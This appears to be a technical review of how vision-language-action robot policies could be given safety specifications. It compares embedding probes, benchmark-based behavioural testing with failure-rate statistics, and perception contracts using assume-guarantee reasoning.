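Some of these policies receive the robot's measured state as an input, so a probe that recovers the gripper's position may only be copying that input. The best evidence that probes can recover more than this comes from *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies a policy called MolmoBot. MolmoBot's joint readings go only to its action head, so its backbone has to work out the gripper's position from the pictures. The researchers moved the simulated arm directly to a series of known poses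 and fitted linear probes to the backbone's embeddings. In simulated houses not used for fitting, the probes recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ of 0.92 at layer 20 and the target object's position with an $R^2$ of 0.75 at layer 21. The error along each axis was smaller than the width of the gripper.

In the same study, probes estimated the distance from the gripper to the target with an error of about 1.3 cm when the gripper was within 15 cm, and about 3.6 cm at 15 to 70 cm. A single probe for the whole range did worse than two separate ones, because the backbone encodes near and far distances along almost unrelated directions. Another probe detected contact between gripper and target with 91.3% accuracy. To check that it was not just tracking progress through a typical episode, the researchers moved the object into the gripper early or out of it during a grasp, and the probe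 still did well above chance. On real recordings from DROID, probes recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.92 in MolmoBot, π0.5 and a third policy, MolmoAct2.

These measurements are respectable, but the part detector in the example cell had to be within 10 mm on every image. If the errors at close range follow a bell curve, a typical error of 13 mm means that only about half of the readings are within 10 mm. For 99% of them to be that accurate, the typical error would have to fall to about 4 mm.

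### Probes for the effect of an action

A requirement derived from a hazard often concerns what will happen next, for example that the arm shall not push a mug off the table. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether OpenVLA's embeddings contain anything about the near future. They averaged the embedding of the scene over all image patches and calculated how much it changed over the next $K$ steps:

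$$\Delta \mathbf e_{t\to t+K} = \mathbf e_{t+K} - \mathbf e_t.$$

Probes then predicted this change from the activations of layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 at time $t$. The data were 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 steps. On the test data, the best probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 for a single step, depending on the group of tasks, and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps. Molinari and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which is large compared with the change over a single step. Probes with access to the layers beat probes that had only the scene embedding, so the layers had added information useful for the prediction. Small neural networks were never significantly better probes than weighted sums.

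The predicted quantity is itself an embedding, which is a problem for a specification. A change in the average of all the image patches has no unit, and averaging removes the information about where in the image the change happened.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, predicted physical quantities instead. Let $\mathbf u$ be a candidate action chunk, $F_{\mathbf u}(x)$ the situation after the robot has carried it out from situation $x$, and $\psi$ a quantity such as the height of a mug. Their probe has the form

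$$\psi(F_{\mathbf u}(x)) \approx \langle \lambda(x), \gamma_\psi(\mathbf u)\rangle,$$

a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding $\lambda(x)$ whose weights $\gamma_\psi(\mathbf u)$ depend on the action. The dependence is there for a good reason. A command to lift by 50 mm raises the mug if the mug is between the fingers and does nothing to it otherwise, so neither the scene nor the action settles the outcome alone.

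They tried this on OpenVLA-OFT with one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they had the simulated robot carry out 32 different action chunks. In episodes not used for fitting, the probe predicted how far a chunk would move each mug with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.98. An ordinary probe for the current height predicted the height after the chunk with an $R^2$ of only 0.64 for one mug and 0.62 for the other. Adding the part that depends on the action raised these to 0.95 and 0.96. Sideways positions were harder to predict, with an $R^2$ as low as 0.59.

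Jeong and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of physical systems, an embedding exists from which such probes can predict several quantities to any desired accuracy. They don't show that training produces such an embedding. Their second theorem, on steering the robot through the probe, assumes an error-free probe, and they leave guarantees for imperfect probes to future work.

### Correcting the policy through a probe

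Buurmeijer and colleagues go a step further and use the probe to change what the robot does. They call a feature *controllable* to a target set $\mathcal C$ at layer $\ell$ if a single map $g_\ell$, applied to that layer's embeddings, yields a trajectory whose feature value lies in $\mathcal C$, whatever the input. In practice they choose a permitted interval from $\xi_{\min}$ to $\xi_{\max}$ and make the smallest change to the embeddings that brings the probe's reading $\hat\xi$ inside it. For a reading above the interval, the change is

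$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

If the reading is below the interval, the software uses the same formula with $\xi_{\min}$, and if the reading is inside the interval, it changes nothing. For example, an embedding $x = (2, 1)$ and a probe with weights $W = (3, 4)$ and no offset give a reading of $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$, which could represent a lift of 10 cm. If the limit is 5 cm, then $u = -5 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, the new embedding is $(1.4, 0.2)$, and the new reading is $4.2 + 0.8 = 5$. The software adds $u$ to every token, which is the smallest total change that shifts their average by $u$. The correction adds about 1% to the computing time.

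They ran the correction on π0.5 with its weights frozen. Three of the tasks used a real robot, with 50 rollouts per method, and one used a simulation, with 100. They compared the correction with the "value vectors" method from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), which needs no robot data. That method finds neurons in the backbone associated with words such as "fast" or "up" and holds them at a fixed strength. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the robot did what the researchers wanted.

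| Desired behaviour | Unmodified policy (%) | Reworded instruction (%) | Value vectors (%) | Probe-based correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |

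The improvement is large and came without any retraining. The robot chose the safe object in 50 of 50 rollouts in both tasks, so we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 6% of rollouts under the same conditions. Those conditions were narrow, because the researchers had fitted each probe on 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy doing the same task. They also counted a rollout as successful once the robot had handled the chosen object, whether or not it could have finished the job with the blender or the oven.

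A further simulated test required the arm to carry an object at a height of either at most 0.10 m or at least 0.20 m. The correction met these limits far more often than the unmodified policy. So did plain clipping, which cuts off any motion command that would break the limit, although it needed a safety margin of 4 cm for the lower limit. An engineer can therefore enforce a position limit without using the embedding, but no simple bound on the motion commands expresses the choice of the banana over the fork.

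Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety in these tasks. They suggest combining it with motion-command filters that do have guarantees, and they leave bounding the effects of altering embeddings to future work.

### The specification a supporter would write

With these results in hand, a supporter of probing could draft the missing component specification. Suppose the gripper carries parts over a clamp with 45 mm to spare and the arm can be off by up to 5 mm. The height may then be off by up to 40 mm, and the requirement might read:

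> "For version 2 of the backbone, the supplied weights $W$ and offset $b$, applied to the average of the layer-20 embeddings, shall give the gripper's height to within 40 mm in at least 99% of images. This applies when the whole gripper is in view, the light is between 300 and 1,000 lux, and the task is on the attached list."

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* contains a definition that comes close to this. A quantity $z$ is "realized" in the embedding $a$, for a class of readouts $\mathcal V$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

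$$\inf_{\gamma \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[d(\gamma(a), z)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

that is, if the best readout in the class has an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. The draft is stricter in two ways. An average error of 40 mm would allow a reading that is 200 mm off once in a while, so the draft limits each image and states how many may fail. The definition also accepts any readout that works, whereas the draft fixes one. Fixing it removes the doubt about who is at fault when a reading is 60 mm off, because the supplier has delivered the backbone and the probe together and answers for both.

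So the draft states a definite, testable property. An engineer can test it as they would the detector, with the gripper at measured heights, and 300 passes out of 300 independent images would again support the 99% figure. The best argument for the probing view is that the draft states such a property, which few descriptions of an embedding do.

The link to safe action is much weaker. The derivation from the clamp assumed that an error in the height reading becomes an error in the height of the arm. That held for the detector because the arm moved to the detected position. In a VLA, the action head receives the embeddings of the individual tokens, not the probe's reading, and Buurmeijer and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the averaged vector determines the action. The robot could therefore move safely even when the reading is off by 60 mm.

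In the interventions, changing the probe's reading changed what the robot did, so the two are connected, but only loosely. In the mug task, the correction by construction always put the reading inside the permitted interval, yet the robot still held the mug by the rim in 26% of rollouts. An engineer would have to establish separately, for each quantity and each policy, whether the action head relies on a quantity the probe can read.

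Validity beyond the test data depends on what the supplier puts on the attached list. MolmoBot's probes worked in houses that were not in the fitting data, which is evidence of transfer, but only within one simulator and one family of tasks. The DROID results came from repeating the analysis on real recordings, so they are evidence that some probe works on those recordings, but not that a probe fitted in simulation would.

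Fixing $W$ and $b$ also ties the draft to one version of the backbone. The supplier's probe still works if a customer puts a different action head on the frozen backbone, but a customer who trains the backbone further has to repeat the test and probably refit the probe. Refitting takes new images with measured heights, and Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that large robot datasets do not always contain such labels. A supplier who wants to make claims beyond the listed tasks would have to test the same $W$ and $b$ on tasks that were not used to fit them.

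## The case for measured behaviour as a specification

Supporters of behavioural characterisation describe a component by its measured results on a defined set of tests, without having to interpret the numbers inside the embedding. A supplier would publish the tests, the conditions and the results, and a customer could repeat the tests.

A supplier could test the backbone alone or a complete policy that contains it. The supplier would prefer the first, because the results could go into a data sheet before anyone knows which robots will use the backbone.

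### Tests of the backbone alone

VLM suppliers already publish results of this kind, such as scores on visual question answering (VQA). In VQA, the model answers questions about pictures, for example how many cups are on a table. If a higher score reliably meant a better robot, engineers could at least use the scores to choose between backbones.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine VLMs into robot policies in the same way. They added one learned token after the image and the instruction, and a small network that converted the token's last-layer embedding into an action chunk. These additions made up less than 1% of the parameters. Every policy received a single camera image and no measured robot state, so it could not use joint angles to make up for a weak backbone. Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights, including the backbone's, on robot data, with the same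 settings for every model within each benchmark.

The policies were tested on three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, the robot attempts 1,000 sequences of five tasks in a scene absent from its training, and the score is the average number of tasks completed. SimplerEnv has four tasks with 24 attempts each, and LIBERO-Long, the hardest part of LIBERO, has ten tasks with 50 attempts each.

| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
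|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

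VQA scores had a linear correlation of 0.84 with success on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO-Long. KosMos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and second on LIBERO-Long. Some of the paper's authors are on Alibaba's Qwen team, so they had no incentive to find that Qwen's lead on Calvin disappears elsewhere.

The negative correlations do not show that better VLMs make worse robots, because with only nine backbones, chance easily produces a correlation of −0.36. A success rate near 50% from 96 attempts also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which covers most of the differences in the SimplerEnv column. The VQA scores were rough too, because Zhang and colleagues averaged 18 benchmarks for the Qwen models but had only four for PaliGemma and one for KosMos-2, and they marked those scores down to compensate.

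A second experiment avoids the problem of comparing unlike models. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL extra training on robot-related question answering, then built the policy as before. One kind of training improved the model's score on its own test questions by 60%, but the policy's Calvin result fell from 3.86 to 3.76. Another improved the model's ability to point at places in an image by about 20%, but the Calvin result fell to 3.78. None of the seven kinds of extra training improved control on Calvin. The losses were small, but a buyer who relied on the improved test scores would have expected a gain.

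Pretraining the backbone helps the policy a great deal. The same Qwen2.5-VL-3B network, trained on robot data from random weights, completed only 1.38 tasks per sequence. But an engineer can't tell from the backbone's VQA scores how much it contributes.

VLM4VLA used no physical robots, but *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) did. It compared three backbones in one policy design and found that a larger backbone was not uniformly better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but the policy only ever folded a shirt with PaliGemma 2. Like VLM4VLA's result, this is hard to summarise in a data sheet.

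Another way to test a backbone is to freeze it, put a simple policy on its embeddings and measure how well the robot does. In *Can Pretrained Vision-Language Embeddings Alone Guide Robot Navigation?*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2025) did this with SigLIP, one of the two vision encoders in OpenVLA. A small simulated robot had to drive to one of five coloured balls in an otherwise empty 3 by 3 metre arena. Its instruction gave the target's colour and rough direction, for example the red ball to its left.

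SigLIP turned the camera image and the instruction into one array each. Subedi and colleagues scaled both arrays to the same length, added them and scaled the sum again. A small network learned to convert the resulting 1,152 numbers into two wheel speeds by imitating an expert controller on about 500 recorded drives. The expert knew the exact position of the target and reached it in all 100 test episodes. The policy built on the embeddings reached it in 74, and its successful drives took 3.2 times as many steps on average.

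The 26 missing points reflect the limits of the simple policy as well as SigLIP, even though this looks like the kind of figure a supplier could publish. The policy received one image at a time and had no memory, so when the ball was out of view it had only the rough direction in the instruction, a problem the expert never had. Even perfect embeddings of a single image would not have shown where an unseen ball was.

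Subedi and colleagues also ran the test with two other pretrained models, CLIP (62% success) and ViLT (40%). Beforehand, they had measured the distance between each model's embeddings of pictures with a ball in the same place and in different places. The distance was larger when the ball's position differed, by 26.5% for SigLIP, 16.3% for ViLT and 13.0% for CLIP. SigLIP ranked first on this quick check, as it did on the robot, but ViLT ranked above CLIP, even though CLIP's success rate on the robot was 22 percentage points higher.

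### Tests of the complete policy

Developers usually test the complete policy on LIBERO, where many policies now succeed in well over 90% of attempts. These scores cover a narrow set of conditions, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects starting in slightly different positions.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten published policies outside those conditions, changing one aspect of the simulation at a time. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees or moved it up to twice as far away, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, or changed the light, textures, image quality or arrangement of the objects. The table gives the success rates of five of the policies.

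| Policy | Unchanged (%) | Camera (%) | Robot pose (%) | Wording (%) | Light (%) | Background (%) | Noise (%) | Layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
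| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 score three points apart under standard conditions and 44 points apart when the camera moves. An engineer who saw only the standard scores would regard them as interchangeable. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in six other publicly available policies. Their standard scores differed by only 1.58 points, but their robustness differed much more, and none was best on every measure.

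A good result in such a table can still mislead. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 81.5% of attempts with reworded instructions because it was largely ignoring the words. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, the policy did about as well as before on the group of tasks that involve different objects. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually went on fetching the original one. A specification that promised tolerance to rewording would have been correct, but a customer could have misread it as a promise that the policy follows instructions.

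Fei and colleagues also applied two disturbances at once to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each combination. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without disturbances, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each disturbance removed its own share of the successes independently of the other, $s_{11}/s_{00}$ would equal the product of $s_{10}/s_{00}$ and $s_{01}/s_{00}$. Their finding amounts to

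$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} < \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \cdot \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

Suppose a policy keeps 80% of its successes when the camera is moved and 70% when the arm starts in a new pose. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 56% under both changes, but it does worse than that. A data sheet that lists each condition separately therefore overstates how well the policy will work in a kitchen where the camera has slipped and the arm starts somewhere new.

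Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found even larger drops in success for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 in *LIBERO-PRO*, using 50 episodes per task. When they moved the objects, success fell to zero in many cases. In one group of tasks, π0.5 still reached 38%, while the other two reached 0%. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, and π0.5 failed completely at about 0.4 units. Both research teams suspect that the policies had memorized positions and movements.

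Newer policies do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.8% on the disturbed tasks of LIBERO-Plus for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of ABot-M0 with a newer Qwen backbone, which succeeded in 96.75% of standard attempts and 80% of LIBERO-Plus variants (8,027 of 10,030). Training data also matter. When Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 episodes with varied conditions, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

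A supporter of measured behaviour would count these studies as a success for the method. The tests found weaknesses that nobody had predicted from the architecture and that can be stated in terms a customer can act on. For example, a customer who reads that a policy fails when the arm starts in a new pose can make sure the arm always starts in the same one.

### Searching for conditions that make a policy fail

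Fei, Zhou and their colleagues chose the disturbances by hand, whereas Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, used an algorithm to search for them. The algorithm could vary 25 simulator parameters, which set two colours and the positions of the objects, the camera and the light.

In each round the algorithm proposes eight environments. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a proposal puts the bowl far from the plate, a repair step moves the objects until the instruction makes sense again. The policy attempts the task four times in each environment, and the algorithm uses the failures to choose its next proposals. It favours environments in which the policy fails often but not always, because a task the policy never completes may be impossible in that environment.

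An algorithm rewarded only for finding failures would tend to find the same weakness repeatedly, so Zhao and colleagues also reward theirs for finding environments that produce different embeddings in the policy. They average the embeddings from the last layer before the action output and reduce them to two numbers, which retain about half of the variation. Two environments count as different if their pairs of numbers fall into different cells of a grid. The search does not require anyone to know what the embeddings mean.

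With 3,200 rollouts per policy, the search found hundreds of environments in which the policy sometimes failed. The success rates on a held-out fifth of them were far below those on the ten standard tasks:

| Policy | Standard tasks (%) | Environments found by the search (%) | Standard tasks after further training (%) | Found environments after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8 | 54.8 | 89.6 | 56.1 |
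| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 47.2 | 93.8 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 38.0 | 95.6 | 81.8 |

The further training used the policy's own successful attempts in the other environments the search had found. It repaired much of the damage in π0.5 and almost none in π0-FAST. All three policies became somewhat worse at the standard tasks.

The 38% for π0.5 doesn't estimate how often the robot would succeed in a kitchen, because the search selected environments for their failures and discarded those in which every attempt failed. Still, one repeatable failure inside a specification's stated conditions is enough to show that they are too wide, and the supplier then has to narrow them or improve the policy. A search that finds no failures doesn't yield a failure rate either, because the algorithm doesn't sample environments in the proportions a robot would meet them.

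### What a number of rollouts can support

To put a figure on the failure rate, engineers need rollouts drawn from the conditions of use. The calculation is the one that turned 300 passes by the part detector into a limit of 1%. For $n$ independent rollouts without a failure, the upper limit $p$ on the failure rate at 95% confidence follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

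For 50 rollouts without a failure, $p$ is about 5.8%. That is the strongest claim that 50 perfect attempts can support, although a developer may be tempted to report them as "100% success". For a limit of 0.1%, solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000.$$

At one minute per rollout, that is about 50 hours of continuous testing without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula at 90% confidence instead of 95% and gets about 45 failure-free episodes for a limit of 5%. For small failure rates, the 95% confidence bound after $n$ failure-free rollouts is close to $3/n$, so showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many rollouts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this to software with a permitted failure rate of one in a billion and gets three billion runs, which no robot laboratory could perform.

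One failure in 50 rollouts raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5.8% to about 9.1%. Comparing two policies also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy by the usual statistical standards. Each SimplerEnv figure is based on 96 attempts, just over a quarter of that number.

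The formula depends on two assumptions that robot tests easily break. One is that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot ran continuously. Suppose an engineer sets up the cell 60 times and runs 50 rollouts each time, for 3,000 in total. If success depends only on the camera's exact position in each set-up, all 50 rollouts in a set-up end the same way. The test then contains 60 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the bound is 4.9% instead of 0.1%.

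The other assumption is that the rollouts are run under the conditions in which the robot will be used. A perfect record with the camera in its usual place does not show how the policy will perform after someone knocks the camera, and the LIBERO-Plus figures show how much that can matter. More rollouts under the usual conditions do not help. The engineer has to vary the conditions in the test, or state the tested conditions as limits and make sure the robot stays within them.

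Choosing a policy by its test results also invalidates the calculation. Zhang and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy with different numbers of actions executed per chunk, and reported the best result. This is reasonable for comparing backbones, since they treated all of them alike. But if a supplier did the same and then computed a bound from the best version's rollouts, the bound would partly reflect luck. The bound needs to come from a new set of rollouts of the selected version.

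### Whether the backbone can take the credit

A bound on the policy's failure rate describes the backbone, action head, cameras and control software together. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT use the same VLM, but when a camera was moved, OpenVLA succeeded in 1.1% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 59.7%. Much of the difference comes from OpenVLA-OFT's additional wrist camera, without which it succeeded in 16.8%. A supplier of the VLM could not have listed these success rates on a data sheet.

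VLM4VLA provides similar pairs. ThinkAct, a policy built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 70.9% on LIBERO-Long, while the same backbone with the simple head reached 45.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ThinkAct did better because it also receives the robot's measured state. π0 has a much more elaborate action head than the simple policy built on its backbone, PaliGemma 1, but the two performed practically the same on Calvin, at 3.51 tasks each. The rest of the policy therefore sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all, and an engineer can find out which only by testing the combination.

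Careful experiments can isolate part of the backbone's contribution. *ScaleVLA* (2026) compares backbones from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, training only the action side and keeping the action network's design, starting weights and training data the same for every backbone. If one policy then beats another by ten points, the backbone is the likely reason. Such a comparison measures the difference between two backbones with one particular action head, which helps in choosing between them but does not guarantee that either meets a requirement.

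Further training is another complication, because the good results came from backbones that robot training had altered, not from the versions the suppliers released. When Zhang and colleagues froze the vision encoder and trained the rest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 3.86 to 2.86 tasks on Calvin, and PaliGemma 1 fell from 3.51 to 0.50.

Supporters of measured behaviour have a straightforward reply, which is to stop separating the parts. An engineer can fix the weights of both the backbone and the action head, treat the pair as one component and characterise that. For the robot cell, the specification might read:

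> "Version 2 of the backbone with version 5 of the action head, receiving a new image after every 25 actions, shall move a part from the bench to the tray without touching the clamp in at least 99.9% of attempts. This applies to the listed arm and parts, with the camera within 2 degrees of its reference direction and light between 300 and 1,000 lux."

An engineer can derive this limit on clamp strikes from a hazard, and 3,000 independent rollouts without a strike would support it. But the test has to record strikes, which the usual benchmarks don't. Zhou and colleagues, for example, count an attempt as successful if the robot reaches the goal at any moment within the time limit, even if it hits the clamp on the way. Whether the requirement should apply to the robot's movements themselves is a separate question.

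The draft states the interval between images because, as *Physical AI* points out, a change in the control rate or in the history of observations changes the system under test. Mohsen and colleagues saw this when they varied the interval for SmolVLA. Random noise in the action head adds further variation. Zhang and colleagues saw the success rate of π0 vary by up to 20 points between repeated runs from the same starting situation.

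The reply works for the owner of one robot cell. It is less useful to the supplier of the backbone, because the embeddings still have no requirement to meet, and an engineer cannot use it to work out which of the two networks to repair after a strike. A second customer who puts the same backbone behind a different action head cannot reuse the 3,000 rollouts and has to run new ones.

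## The case for contracts at a component interface

Supporters of interface contracts want engineers to be able to check each part of a robot cell separately and still draw a conclusion about the whole, so that they don't have to retest the whole cell for each new combination of parts. They accept that nobody can write a complete specification of a lane or a pedestrian, but think a safe machine doesn't need one, because a controller can tolerate some error in its inputs and engineers can calculate how much. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out that it is hard to define a lane by pixel brightness but easy to require that a car stay inside its lane. Engineers can use that requirement to derive how much error in the car's perceived position is acceptable.

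### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The method behind this view is assume-guarantee reasoning, which replaces one claim about a whole system with a smaller claim about each part. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, explain it with an emergency braking system in which a neural network classifies traffic lights. The property to prove, $P$, is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the light is red. Engineers choose an assumption $A$, here that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. They check the brakes and the vehicle, $M_1$, under that assumption, and check separately that the network, $M_2$, satisfies it:

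$$\frac{M_1 \models A \rightarrow P \qquad M_2 \models A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P}$$

If both statements above the line are true, then the one below it is too, so the combined system has property $P$. Checking $M_1$ is ordinary engineering because it concerns only how fast the car stops once the network outputs "red". If the manufacturer later fits different brakes, engineers repeat that check and don't need to recheck the network.

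Checking the network is much harder. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed grouping similar training inputs into regions and using a solver to prove that the network gives every input in a region the same label. They had done this for 177 regions in a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, though for 52 of these they proved only that the network avoids particular wrong labels. For inputs outside the proven regions, a monitor would trigger a fail-safe action. But each network in that system had five inputs and 300 hidden units, while a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels would give a network 1.8 million inputs. Later work mostly stopped trying to prove properties of the network and used data to bound its error instead.

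### A perception contract and its two duties

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines such a bound for systems in which a learned component estimates a physical state. Let $h(x, c)$ be the perceived value that the camera and network produce when the true state is $x$ and the conditions, such as light and weather, are $c$. A perception contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted perceived values. Anyone who relies on the contract has two duties.

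The first is conformance, which requires the reported value to stay inside the set, so that $h(x, c) \in M(x)$ for every state and condition in the stated range. The second is sufficiency, which Li and colleagues call correctness. It requires the closed loop, in which each movement changes the next picture and so the next movement, to be safe at every step for every value in the set.

Suppose a gripper is $x$ mm to one side of the line along which it has to descend. The camera system reports an offset $y$ that lies within $e$ mm of $x$, and the arm moves back by half of $y$. The contract is $M(x) = [x - e,\ x + e]$. Writing $y = x + d$ with $|d| \le e$, the new offset is

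$$|x'| = \left|x - \tfrac{1}{2}(x + d)\right| \le 0.5\,|x| + 0.5\,e.$$

With $e = 8$ and a start at 20 mm, the reported value lies between 12 and 28 mm. The arm moves back by half that value, 6 to 14 mm, and ends at most 14 mm from the line. This bound falls to 11 mm after the second correction and 9.5 mm after the third, and it approaches 8 mm with further corrections. If the fingers clear the part whenever the offset is at most 10 mm, three corrections are enough, provided each error is at most 8 mm. This argument meets the sufficiency duty without any knowledge of the network.

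An engineer can also work backwards from the hazard. After three corrections the bound is $e + (20 - e)/8$, and setting this to 10 mm gives an $e$ of about 8.6 mm. This becomes the requirement for the supplier of the camera system, derived in the same way as the part detector's 10 mm.

The two duties are in tension. Widening the set makes conformance easier for the supplier, but with $e = 12$ the bounds would never fall below 12 mm and sufficiency would fail. Letting the set depend on the state helps. If the error is at most $2 + 0.3|x|$ mm, this limit is still 8 mm at the start but shrinks as the gripper approaches the line, and the bounds become 14, 10.1 and about 7.6 mm.

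### Lane keeping and automatic landing

Hsieh and colleagues built contracts of this kind for a simulated car that used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. Other software calculated the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane from the markings, and a standard steering formula acted on these values.

Hsieh and colleagues chose the centre of each set by regression on simulated images with varied roads and lighting, and based its size on the safety requirement. They used program-analysis software to find the perceived values that would make the controller steer dangerously, then took the largest set around the centre that excludes those values. Sufficiency holds by construction, and a software verification tool confirmed it. They measured conformance rather than proving it. With narrow environmental variations and finely divided sets, the contract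 could match the network more than 90% of the time, but the match was poor in some parts of the state space. They attribute the poor matches to the strictness of their safety condition.

Li and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, fitting the set to data and then narrowing the conditions until the safety proof succeeded. Their simulated aircraft ran real vision software and approached the runway from 2.3 km away at a height of 120 m. A neural network found key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turned them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The algorithm calculated every position the aircraft could reach given any permitted value at each step, and checked whether all these positions lay inside a series of shrinking boxes leading to the touchdown point. When some did not, it removed lighting conditions with large errors, divided the starting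 positions more finely, and tried again.

After 12 rounds the proof succeeded, with 92.4% of about 40,000 samples inside the contract's sets. The algorithm had removed very dim and very bright light, as well as a region of nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the runway's key points. Eight of ten simulated landings under the removed conditions violated the requirement, and none of 30 under the remaining conditions did. For another group of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed. Li and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated racing drone in fog and changing light. The sets held only 72.4% of the samples, but all 20 test flights under the accepted conditions stayed safe.

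For a safety engineer, the accepted conditions may be the most useful result. The part detector's specification stated a range of 300 to 1,000 lux without deriving it, whereas this algorithm computed which light conditions the landing system could tolerate.

### A requirement computed without the network

A contract can also come entirely from the conventional parts of the system. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derived such a contract for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading error in degrees. The industry partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

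Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled only the controller and the aircraft. They divided distance and heading into three ranges each and allowed any estimate to occur at any time. An algorithm then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that could lead to them. Excluding those estimates gives the weakest assumption, the least demanding requirement that still keeps the aircraft safe. In the model, a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it meets that assumption.

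Suppose the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m right of the line and points 11.7 to 35 degrees further right. In the model, the only safe command is a left turn. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so the requirement for that situation permits all three, although two are wrong.

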